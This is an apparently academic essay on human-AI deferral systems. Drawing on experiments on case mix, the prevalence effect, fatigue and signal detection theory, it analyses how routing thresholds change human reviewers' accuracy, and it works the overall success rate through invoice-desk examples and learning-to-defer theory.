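If a routing rule changes the rest of a clerk's work and she handles the same invoice differently as a result, case-level stability fails. Her changed behaviour then changes review success (the behaviour effect), and the new mix of cases may change it too.

To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to give the same cases to reviewers randomly assigned to two routing conditions, then compare their success on each kind of case. The conditions can differ in which other cases the reviewers see, how many there are, or what the reviewers learn about the machine's answer. A company can't isolate the effect by comparing its records from before and after a change of threshold, because the clerks saw different invoices in the two periods.

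### How a pile becomes lopsided

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, ran an experiment of this kind on the mix of cases. They first checked whether three routing methods produce lopsided sets of cases. Selective Prediction routes the cases on which the classifier's highest class probability is low. Compare Confidence also trains a model of human error and routes by the difference between the two models' confidence. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the routing score together.

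In a collection of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the three methods routed about 10% of all images to reviewers, but between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images. If collapsed lungs were equally rare among the test images, they made up roughly 12% to 16% of the routed images. The methods greatly over-selected the rare class, but most of the images that reviewers received would still have shown no collapsed lung.

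The rare class can also make up most of the routed cases. In three other collections, Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class and retrained the models. With galaxies in two classes and tweets in three, that class's share of the routed cases rose from about half to about nine-tenths. With Compare Confidence on galaxies, however, it rose only from 46% to 67%. Among ten classes of everyday pictures, it rose from about 6% to about 30%. A model trained on few examples of a class tends to be unsure about it, so low scores are concentrated in that class.

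### The galaxy experiment

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an uneven mix of cases changes people's judgment. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth ones, which fade gradually in all directions, and non-smooth ones, which have visible structure such as spiral arms. Participants knew that an AI model had passed these images on to a person. They did not know the model's predictions or the mix of the two types, and they got no feedback on their answers.

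One group received 75 images of each class, another received 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth images, and a third received 15 smooth and 135 non-smooth. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, one for each class, so on average the groups judged the same galaxies within each class. Any difference between groups in accuracy within a class therefore comes from the reviewers' behaviour. The two figures marked "about" below follow from the published averages.

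| Mix of images | Right on smooth images | Right on non-smooth images | Right on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was common and better on whichever was rare, although the rise from 72% to 79% on smooth images was not statistically significant.

The mix had no significant main effect on accuracy (p = 0.735), even though the last column shows a drop of about ten points. The results differ because the regression's main effect gives the two classes equal weight, regardless of how many images of each people saw. With equal weights, the three groups scored about 74%, 75% and 72%, because gains on the rare class nearly offset losses on the common one. The interaction between mix and class was highly significant, showing that the mix affected the two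 classes differently. In a separate regression meant to detect fatigue, Pesenti and colleagues left the class out, and there the mix did have a significant effect (p = 0.007).

Review success is measured per case, so the last column is what matters to a company. The earlier formula for a change in a_h splits each drop into a composition effect and a behaviour effect. Going from the even mix to 90% smooth lowers a_h by about two points through composition, since smooth images were already slightly harder for people, and by about eight through behaviour. Going to 10% smooth raises it by about two points through composition and lowers it by about eleven through behaviour. A forecast that assumed case-level stability would have been wrong by roughly ten points both times.

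### The test-taker's effect

Students who have answered "B" to five multiple-choice questions in a row sometimes change a correct sixth "B" because they expect the answers to vary. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect. Pesenti and colleagues think people here similarly expected a more even mix of galaxies and adjusted their answers toward it. They argue that boredom or inattention would instead have made people miss more of the rare class.

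The published rates imply that participants' answers stayed surprisingly even. People shown 90% smooth galaxies called about 57% of the images smooth, and people shown 10% called about 40% smooth. In the first group, answering "smooth" every time would have been correct for 90% of the images, 25 percentage points above the group's average accuracy.

Pesenti and colleagues also looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. In both lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. I would expect that result even if participants ignored runs.

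Long runs consist mostly of the common answer, so a switch after one is usually to the rare answer, which is usually wrong. Even if each answer in the mostly smooth group were independent of the one before, accuracy on switches would fall from about 64% after a single answer to about 43% after a run of five. The regression adjusts for the participant and the image but not for the direction of the switch. The even split of answers is therefore better evidence for the test-taker's effect than the runs are, and Pesenti and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

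Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to professional review. The participants were lay people who spent about ten minutes on the task. Pesenti and colleagues had removed poor images, galaxies seen edge-on, and images on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed, so the remaining images were probably clearer than the cases routed to reviewers in practice. A professional who reviews a lopsided mix of cases for months would presumably notice the imbalance.

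### The prevalence effect

Older research on visual search found the opposite pattern, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated baggage X-rays. People missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags held one, and 46% when 2% did.

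Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave screeners five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again.

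*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) came closest to measuring the effect on real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six.

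The cases were the same, so the composition effect can't explain the gap. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, for example, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this knowledge should have made the radiologists less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. They also point out that nobody could run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer.

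### A shifted criterion

People could miss rare targets because they see less well, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious a case looks is a single number. For cases without a target, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For cases with a target, the mean is d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of case apart. She reports a target when the impression exceeds a criterion x.

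If π is the share of cases with a target and both kinds of error cost the same, she gets the most cases right by reporting a target whenever one is more likely than not. Solving for the impression at which the two are equally likely gives

x = d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d′

With d′ = 2, the results are:

| Share of cases with a target | Best criterion x | Targets missed | False alarms among other cases | All cases right |
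|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 2% | 93% |

The reviewer distinguishes targets from non-targets equally well in both rows. When targets are rare, she misses more than half of them, which is the right tradeoff if every error counts the same. Keeping the criterion at 1.00 would have left her review success at 84%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 10% prevalence is again 1.00. The prevalence effect can therefore raise review success and still be dangerous where misses are the worse error.

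Experimental results fit this account well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants became more inclined to report no target, with an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

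In the mammography study, d′ works out to about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, though, the difference could be chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. If this is right, reminding reviewers how serious a miss is may help less than shortening their sessions.

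For a clerk who checks the software's invoice readings, the "target" is a wrong reading. Suppose her d′ is 2, she corrects every error she notices, and she uses the best criterion for each pile. If 60% of the routed readings are wrong, she keeps 79% of the right ones and repairs 89% of the wrong ones. If the company raises the threshold until only 10% of the routed readings are wrong, she keeps 98% and repairs 46%. Because the keep rate k and the repair rate f both depend on the share of routed readings that are wrong, a company can't safely measure them under one routing rule and assume they hold under another.

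Her adjustment helps the company here. With the new rates, 93% of the second pile ends up right, whereas her old rates would give only 80%, which is worse than the 90% the software achieved without her.

### Why feedback reverses the effect

Participants in the galaxy experiment and the search experiments received different information, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and, without telling them, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when they learned after each dot whether they had been right, and more of them blue when they didn't.

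Lyu and colleagues explain this by proposing that people can monitor both their errors and their answers. With feedback, a person notices that most of her errors are now false alarms, so she reports fewer targets. Without feedback, she notices only that she keeps answering "no", suspects that she is missing targets, and starts to answer "yes" more often.

The galaxy participants had no feedback, and their results fit this pattern. With "smooth" as the target, d′ is about 1.4 in the balanced and mostly smooth groups and 1.2 in the mostly non-smooth group. Participants distinguished the galaxies about equally well in each group, and the groups differed mainly in how readily they said "smooth". Pesenti and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. It overlaps with the test-taker's effect but does not require people to react to runs of identical answers.

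The reversal is less reliable in other tasks. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, people missed more of them with feedback. Without feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but false alarms increased. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal white blood cells. Both groups showed the prevalence effect with feedback and little or none without it.

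The prevalence effect may still be strong in practice, even though clerks and radiologists seldom learn straight away whether a decision was right. The radiologists in the mammography study showed it without immediate feedback, and they already knew that cancer is rare in screening. Reviewers' beliefs about the mix of cases probably matter more than feedback. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that routed cases may be unevenly distributed. That would probably help with the common class, but earlier work that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe found the prevalence effect in people who had only been told how rare the targets were. A warning could therefore replace one behaviour effect with the other.

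Reviewers' beliefs about the mix of cases can also persist after the mix changes. Twelve of the novices in the blood-cell experiment received feedback in the first half, by the end of which 20% of the cells were abnormal. When the share then returned to 50% without feedback, they remained just as reluctant to report an abnormal cell through all 120 images. Clerks may similarly keep applying the standards they used for the old pile for some time after a company moves its threshold.

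Trainers can also use this persistence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, and only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy added short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary searches, but it also increased false alarms.

### What reviewers know about the machine's answer

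Reviewers can also infer from routing that the machine's confidence in a case was low, and they may see its answer too. Pesenti and colleagues summarize two earlier studies of such effects. Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that showing people the model's prediction pulled their answers toward it (anchoring) and affected their performance. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on cases a model had routed to them than on randomly chosen ones. Because the cases differed as well as the conditions, this comparison does not isolate an effect on behaviour, and feeling more capable does not mean that people's answers were more accurate.

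At the invoice desk, a clerk anchored on the software's reading keeps more of the right readings and corrects fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose showing her the reading raises k, the share of right readings she keeps, from 90% to 98%, and lowers f, the share of wrong readings she corrects, from 80% to 70%. Review success then falls by about three points on a pile where the software was right 40% of the time, but rises by about six points on one where it was right 90% of the time. Anchoring therefore does the most harm on a small pile of very doubtful cases, which is what a company gets when it automates as much as it can.

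The company could hide the software's reading on those cases. The reading would then no longer anchor the clerk's judgment, but the clerk would also lose its help. Pesenti and colleagues cite a related complaint by Banerjee and colleagues (2024) that systems of this kind leave the expert to resolve the hardest cases alone.

### Workload and fatigue

Moving the threshold also changes the amount of review work. If the clerks have 60 hours a month for review, they can spend 12 minutes on each of 300 invoices, 9 minutes on each of 400, or less than 4 minutes on each of 1,000. Unless the company hires more clerks, routing a larger share of invoices to review leaves less time for each one or creates a growing backlog. Whether less time lowers the clerks' success depends on how much of the 12 minutes they needed, which may have been only one minute for a clear scan.

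Most of the measurements concern fatigue over a working day, which is related to volume but distinct from it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also cites a study of radiology residents whose performance declined over each workday and partly recovered after the midday break, though less so toward the end of the week.

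Accuracy can decline during a session even when the work is simple. In a public collection of picture labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. The researchers were looking for declines, so these nine cases are evidence that large drops occur but not that they are common. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment stayed level throughout.

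Mou and colleagues built a routing system that allows for this drift. It learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and adjusts for whether her recent answers were right. It sends her more cases when she is accurate and keeps more for the machine as she tires. They compared it with a standard system that ignores time, using simulated experts whose changes in accuracy were modelled on three real annotators. Overall accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though there were only 200 answers per annotator and the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

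Most of the improvement came from knowing the simulated expert's usual pattern. Without any information about her recent answers, the system lost at most 0.4 points. That information mattered more when she departed from her usual pattern. Mou and colleagues also found clear gains on chest X-rays, but they had exaggerated the fatigue curve in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart. The size of those gains is therefore weak evidence of what a real hospital would see.

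The simulated experts tire as the sequence of pictures advances, regardless of how many they review. At the fortieth picture, an expert is equally accurate whether the system has sent her five of the earlier ones or all thirty-nine. The experiments therefore show how routing can respond to fatigue, but not how routing causes it. Mou and colleagues mention a model by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy depends on the cases a person has already handled, improving as she settles into the task and then declining. Under that model the threshold directly affects fatigue, because a reviewer who is sent fewer cases in the morning is more accurate in the afternoon.

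A system that routes fewer cases to a tired reviewer also gets less data on her accuracy, which it can measure only on the cases it sends her. If it almost stops sending them, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

### Which way review success moves

Suppose the company raises its threshold, so that the clerks receive more invoices and a smaller share of the readings they check are wrong. The table shows the likely direction of each behavioural effect, assuming that all errors count equally and that most of the readings the clerks checked were already correct.

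| Change in the clerks' work | Right readings kept | Wrong readings repaired | Review success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become rarer, and the clerks know it | More | Fewer | Rises |
| Errors become rarer, and the clerks expect more of them | Fewer | The same or more | Falls |
| Less time per invoice, or longer sessions | Probably fewer | Probably fewer | Falls |
| More practice for new clerks | Probably more | Probably more | Rises |

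The evidence for the first two rows comes from experiments with images. The last two have less support, because none of these studies varied the number of routed cases while keeping the cases themselves the same. Several of the changes can happen together and cancel out. A clerk who has less time but has learned that errors are rare might have the same review success as before while letting many more wrong payments through.

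## How the overall rate behaves when review performance is stable

The overall success rate R is easiest to predict when review performance is stable, which can mean two things. Constant review success means that a_h has the same value whichever cases the rule sends to people. Case-level stability still allows a_h to change with the mix of cases, as it did at the desk with easy, middling and hard invoices.

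### What constant review success requires

Suppose the clerks get 240 of 300 invoices right, or 80%. The company then raises the threshold and sends them 400, and they get 320 right, which is still 80%. If they still get 240 of the original 300 right, they got 80 of the 100 additional invoices right, which is also 80%.

The same argument works for any two thresholds. Under case-level stability, the routed cases that people get right, as a share of all cases, are the integral of q(s)·g(s) up to τ, where q(s) is human success at score s and g(s) is the density of scores. If a_h is the same at every threshold, this integral always equals a_h·G(τ), where G(τ) is the share of cases below τ. Subtracting the equation for a threshold τ₁ from the one for a higher threshold τ₂ gives

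∫ from τ₁ to τ₂ of q(s)·g(s) ds = a_h · (G(τ₂) − G(τ₁))

So the average of q over the band between the two thresholds is a_h. Since this holds for every band, however narrow, q(s) equals a_h at essentially every score that occurs. Conversely, if q is constant, so is a_h.

Cases with the same score can still differ in difficulty. But on average, the invoices that the software finds hardest must be no harder for the clerks than any others. To see how demanding this is, write p(s) for the machine's success at score s. Suppose that the keep rate k and the repair rate f are the same at every score. Then

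q(s) = f + (k − f)·p(s)

If the score is informative, p(s) varies with s, so q is constant only if k equals f. With the earlier values of 0.86 for k and 0.56 for f, people would be right on 71% of the cases where the machine has a 50% chance of being right, and on 86% of those where it is certain to be right.

Review success could also stay constant without case-level stability. Clerks who receive fewer but harder invoices might spend more time on each one, and the extra time might exactly offset the added difficulty. This could easily happen for one change of threshold, but it is very unlikely to happen at every threshold.

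### Moving a band of cases from review to automation

Case-level stability alone is enough to work out what happens to R when the company automates more. Take a band of cases that people now review and that makes up a share b of all cases. Let q_B be people's average success in the band and p_B the machine's. If the company lowers its threshold so that the system accepts the whole band, b·p_B right results replace b·q_B. Nothing changes for the other cases, so

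**change in R = b · (p_B − q_B)**

For example, moving the 300 middling invoices from the clerks to the software changes R by 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.92), or −3.6 points, which is the drop from 92.4% to 88.8% found earlier.

If the clerks also change how they work, the formula needs a second term, equal to the share of cases still under review times the average change in the clerks' success rate on them. In this example, only the hard invoices, a tenth of the total, would still be reviewed. The clerks' success rate on those would have to rise by 36 points, from 60% to 96%, to make up for the loss.

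For a very narrow band at the threshold, the formula gives the slope of R against coverage:

dR/dc = p(τ) − q(τ)

Whether moving the threshold raises the overall rate therefore depends on whether the machine or people are more accurate on the cases at the threshold. The averages a and a_h, which are the figures a company usually has, don't describe these cases, because the next invoices to move to the software have the highest scores in the clerks' pile and would have the lowest in the software's. With the middling and hard invoices under review, the averages are 98% and 84%. Treating both as fixed in the formula for R suggests that each invoice moved to the software adds 0.14 correct results on average, but each middling invoice moved loses 0.12.

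### Where the overall rate peaks

With constant review success, the slope is p(τ) − a_h. Suppose too that the machine's success rate rises with the score. If people are more accurate than the machine even at the highest score, automating more cases always lowers R, and the company gets the most correct results by reviewing everything. It may still automate to save labour, but more results will be wrong. If the machine is more accurate than people even at the lowest score, any review lowers R, and the company should automate everything.

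Otherwise, p(s) crosses a_h at some score. The machine is more likely than people to be correct on cases above that score and less likely on cases below it, so R peaks when the threshold is set at that score. The peak value is the average, over all cases, of the larger of p(s) and a_h. It exceeds the success rate of either the machine or people alone because each does better on some of the cases.

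Here is an example that can be worked out exactly. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the machine's success is p(s) = 0.5 + 0.5s, and review success is 0.9. At coverage c, the system accepts the scores from 1 − c to 1, on which the machine's average success is a = 1 − 0.25c. Then

R = c·(1 − 0.25c) + (1 − c)·0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1c − 0.25c²

The machine alone is right on 75% of cases and people alone on 90%. The machine is right on 90% of cases with a score of 0.8. Setting the threshold there gives 20% coverage, and the overall rate, R, peaks at 91%. At 40% coverage, R is back to 90%, so the company could automate two-fifths of the work and get as many right results as when people did all of it. It can meet a target of 85% with coverage up to 69%. Chatrath and colleagues point out that if each review costs the same, the cheapest rule that meets a target is the one with the highest coverage, so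 for the 85% target this company would choose 69%.

Comparing average accuracy would mislead this company between 20% and 40% coverage. At 30%, the machine is right on 92.5% of accepted cases, compared with 90% for review, but it would be right on only 85% of the next cases accepted.

The curve is also nearly level around its peak, with R at 90.75% for both 10% and 30% coverage. A general result that Jitkrittum and colleagues prove for two models explains this. The loss from sending a case to the wrong model is the difference between the two models' chances of being right on it, after allowing for any penalty for using the second. That difference is small near the crossing, so a company that can't locate its peak exactly should lean toward more automation, which saves reviews and loses very little accuracy.

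### When the curve has only one peak

If review success is constant and the machine's success always rises with the score, R is concave in coverage. Each increase in automation accepts cases with lower scores, so the slope, p(τ) − a_h, keeps falling. Once R starts to fall, it keeps falling as coverage increases, so the coverages that meet a given target form a single interval. If human success varies with the score, R is still concave as long as the machine's advantage over people, p(s) − q(s), rises with the score. This condition resembles the one under which Jitkrittum and colleagues prove confidence-based routing optimal.

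Chatrath and colleagues use a weaker condition, calling a routing score monotone if accepted-case success, a, never falls as the threshold rises. They mention that the stronger condition of success rising at every score would be sufficient, but they do not require it. Their condition means only that cases newly accepted when the threshold is lowered are no better, on average, than those already accepted. It does not guarantee that the overall rate has a single peak, as the following example shows. At an invoice desk, clerks get 70% right whatever they receive, and the software accepts groups of invoices in order of score.

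| Invoices accepted, highest scores first | Software right in the newest group | Accepted-case success a | Overall success R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.0% |
| First 400 | 100% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Next 300 | 60% | 82.9% | 79.0% |
| Last 300 | 75% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Accepted-case success falls at every step, so the score is monotone in the weaker sense, but R rises, falls and rises again. This could happen if the software gives its lowest scores to faint scans that it usually reads correctly, and middling scores to new layouts that it often misreads. A company that has a target of 80% and raises coverage gradually will stop at 60%, where R is about to drop below the target. It won't discover that R is above the target again from 90% coverage onward, and that it could therefore meet the target without any review. Small bumps can also appear by chance in a limited test sample, so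 a company should check a second peak on new cases before relying on it.

### The ceiling, and what a point of review success is worth

R is at most the larger of a and a_h, so if review success is constant at 90%, R can exceed 90% only where the machine is right on more than 90% of the cases it keeps. If a company's software never does that, even on its highest scores, the company can't reach a target of 91% at any threshold. Software that is better on average won't help unless it also exceeds 90% on some group of cases that the rule can select. The same limit applies to the clinical-audit test by Chatrath and colleagues, who assume a review success of 0.9.

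At a fixed threshold, each one-point change in review success changes R by 1 − c points. If the company overestimates its clerks' success rate by ten points, its forecast of R is too high by one point at 90% coverage and by seven points at 30%. The forecast therefore depends less on the assumed success rate when more cases are automated.

The effect on staffing can be much larger, because a company that learns its reviewers are worse than it thought will have to choose another threshold. The next table uses the same evenly spread scores and the same machine, with a target of 85%.

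| Constant review success | Highest coverage that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 100% | 77% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 85% | 60% |
| 82% | 46% |
| Below 81.6% | None |

Compared with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, perfect reviewers would let the company automate only eight percentage points more of its cases, while reviewers who are right 82% of the time would force it to automate 23 points fewer. When reviewers get worse, the company has to make up the loss by sending more cases to review, and each added case gains a_h − p(τ). That gain is about 0.25 with reviewers at 90% and coverage at 69%, but about 0.05 with reviewers at 82% and coverage at 46%. As the gain shrinks, even a small decline in review success takes many more reviews to offset.

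### The same average with harder cases

Now keep the machine and the scores, but let human success be q(s) = 0.8 + 0.2s. These reviewers are right on 80% of the cases with the lowest scores and on nearly all of those with the highest. Their average over all cases is still 90%. At coverage c, review success is 0.9 − 0.1c, and

R = 0.9 − 0.15c²

R no longer has a peak. Reviewers now outperform the machine at every score below 1, by 0.3·(1 − s), so each step of automation lowers R. For comparison, the table includes reviewers with the opposite pattern, q(s) = 1 − 0.2s, who do best at the scores where the machine does worst.

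| Coverage | R if q(s) = 0.9 | R if q(s) = 0.8 + 0.2s | R if q(s) = 1 − 0.2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| 69% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Highest coverage for R ≥ 85% | about 69% | about 58% | about 76% |

All these reviewers would get 90% right on a random sample of cases, so such a test could not distinguish them. A company that assumed constant review success and chose 69% coverage would expect an overall rate of 85%, but with the reviewers in the middle column it would get about 83%. To reach its target, it would have to review 42% of cases instead of 31%, an increase of over a third.

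A reviewer who keeps every right output and repairs 60% of the wrong ones at every score would produce q(s) = 0.8 + 0.2s. The peak vanishes because she is right wherever the machine is right, so automating a case can save her time but can never correct a mistake of hers. Even a perfect routing score couldn't raise R above the 90% she achieves by reviewing everything. The combination can beat people alone only if the machine is right on some cases that people get wrong and the rule can find enough of them.

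### Chow's rule and learning to defer as routing rules

When reviewers' success rate is constant, Chow's rule maximizes R if the fixed penalty for rejecting a case equals the reviewers' chance of error, 1 − a_h. In the first example, the penalty is 0.1, which puts the threshold at a score of 0.8, where R peaks.

To apply this rule, a company only has to know whether each case falls above or below its review success rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper on the two-class version, points out that with a penalty of 0.2, it makes no difference whether a label's probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

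The penalty can vary with the case x, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If the penalty is a person's chance of error on the case, 1 − q(x), the system should send the case to a person exactly when p(x) ≤ q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the machine's and the person's chances of being right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this is the best rule for learning to defer when all errors count equally. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* reports that researchers typically assume a constant penalty, though it may vary in reality.

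Reviewing a case also takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at α if the expert is wrong, plus a fee β in every case. If accepting a wrong output costs 1, the system should route a case when

α·(1 − q(x)) + β < 1 − p(x)

With α = 1, this is Lonkar's condition for review to be worth its cost. In the example with constant review success, a fee of 0.05 raises the best coverage from 20% to 30% and lowers R by only a quarter of a point. An α below 1 would suit a company where a reviewer's mistake does less harm than the machine's, perhaps because clerks leave notes that make mistakes easier to trace.

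Comparing people with the machine case by case requires more information than Chow's rule does. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat automation as a choice of which cases to give to the algorithm, and argue that choosing well depends on estimating both human and algorithmic error for each case. The estimate of human success also has to allow for information that the machine lacks, which the expert may have in Mozannar and Sontag's model. For example, a clerk might know that a supplier has just raised its prices. The software doesn't have this information, but it can learn from her past decisions that she does well on that supplier's invoices.

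Mozannar and Sontag show that the obvious way to build such a system can fail when the machine is too simple to learn everything. That method trains the machine on all cases, trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and sends each case to the machine or the expert, whichever has the higher confidence. In their example, the cases come from two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the machine can only separate the two labels with a straight line. A line fitted to all the cases will probably separate the labels badly in both groups. A line fitted to the smaller group alone does as well there as any classifier could, and the system can leave the larger group to the expert.

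The second machine might score worse on a test over all cases, even though the system that uses it has the higher R. Mozannar and Sontag expect such gains to be larger when data or the machine's capacity is limited. The approach also depends heavily on case-level stability. The machine never learned to handle the cases on which the expert was strong, so it can't take them over if she leaves or starts making mistakes on them.

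A simpler compromise is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of case. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* describes a proposal by Fumera and colleagues to use several class-related rejection thresholds when the probability estimates are badly off. An invoice desk could similarly set one threshold for domestic suppliers and another for foreign ones, if its clerks stop outperforming the software at different scores in the two groups.

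### When people can review only so many cases

None of these rules ensures that there are enough reviewers. At the peak in the first example, people still review 80% of the cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier model by Pietraszek that minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the rejection rate below a set limit. A company that wants to maximize R under such a limit does best to rank cases by people's advantage over the machine, q(x) − p(x), and review them from the top until capacity runs out or the advantage reaches zero.

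If review success is constant, this ranking orders cases by the machine's chance of success, lowest first. The company lowers the threshold until the clerks can review every routed case. In the example, with capacity for 30% of cases, R is 84.75%. The machine is right on 65% of the cases at the threshold, so each further point of capacity would add 0.25 points to R.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of deferred cases is equivalent to charging a fixed penalty for each deferral. Here the penalty that leads to 30% review is also 0.25. Hiring another reviewer is therefore worthwhile if an extra 0.25 correct results per reviewed case is worth more to the company than the review costs in wages.

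The value of extra review capacity also depends on whether review success varies with the score. With q(s) = 0.8 + 0.2s, the clerks should review the same low-scoring cases, but R is only 82.65%, and further capacity adds 0.21 per case instead of 0.25. Assuming constant review success therefore overestimates the value of extra capacity at this level. At 80% capacity it underestimates that value, because it implies that more reviewers would add nothing when they would still add 0.06 per case.

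It can be hard to fill the available review capacity exactly when the system cannot distinguish between many of the cases. Suppose the clerks can review 100 invoices and the software distinguishes only three kinds. A fixed rule then has to send all invoices of a kind to review or none of them.

| Kind | Invoices | Extra right results per review | Extra right results if clerks review all of them |
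|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| B | 50 | 0.28 | 14 |
| C | 50 | 0.28 | 14 |

Reviewing all of kind A gives 18 extra right results but leaves 40 reviews unused, because 40 is too few to cover all of B or all of C. Reviewing B and C instead uses the full capacity and gives 28. Reviewing all of kind A and 40 randomly chosen invoices of kind B gives 29.2.

Charusaie and Samadi prove that, when there are finitely many kinds of case, finding the best rule that makes no random choices is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. It is as difficult as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Allowing random choices makes the problem much easier, and they solve it with a generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best test for a given rate of false alarms. When reviews are limited, the best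 rule sends people the cases where their advantage is above a cut-off and chooses randomly among the cases exactly at the cut-off.

A desk with finely graded scores will rarely need to choose at random between tied cases, but one that relies on a model's stated confidence may have hundreds of cases tied at "90%". A limit on the average share of cases reviewed doesn't prevent a backlog at the end of the month, when many suppliers send their invoices at once.

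### Arguments for and against assuming constant review success

The best argument for the assumption is that evaluators often have nothing better to use, because a company testing new software seldom has human results for the cases that each possible rule would route. Chatrath and colleagues therefore let evaluators either measure review success or declare a value for it, and in the latter case they state every conclusion as conditional on that value. This is transparent, because a reader who thinks 90% is too optimistic can easily recalculate R with 80% at the same threshold. When coverage is high, R will hardly change.

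The assumption is still probably wrong in most applications because human and machine errors overlap, as described earlier. Chatrath and colleagues also warn that a more selective rule may send people harder cases. A cautious company might use the lower end of a confidence interval for review success instead of its best estimate. This would help account for the uncertainty from a small sample, but not for differences between the cases used to test reviewers and the cases they later receive.

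A less obvious problem is that the assumption favours systems with good routing scores. Suppose a second machine is also right on 75% of cases, like the one in the example, but its score ranks every right output above every wrong one. Both machines accept 75% of cases. The reviewer again keeps every right output and repairs 60% of the wrong ones, so they would get 90% right on either machine's full set of cases.

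| Routing score | R assuming a_h = 90% | Actual R | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, as before | 83.4% | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Perfect ordering | 97.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 points |

With the perfect score, the reviewer receives only errors and corrects 60% of them. The perfect score is still better, but by about 8 points rather than the 14 expected under the assumption. If reviewers share some of the machines' weaknesses, the real differences between systems will therefore probably be smaller than those calculated using the same value of a_h for every system.

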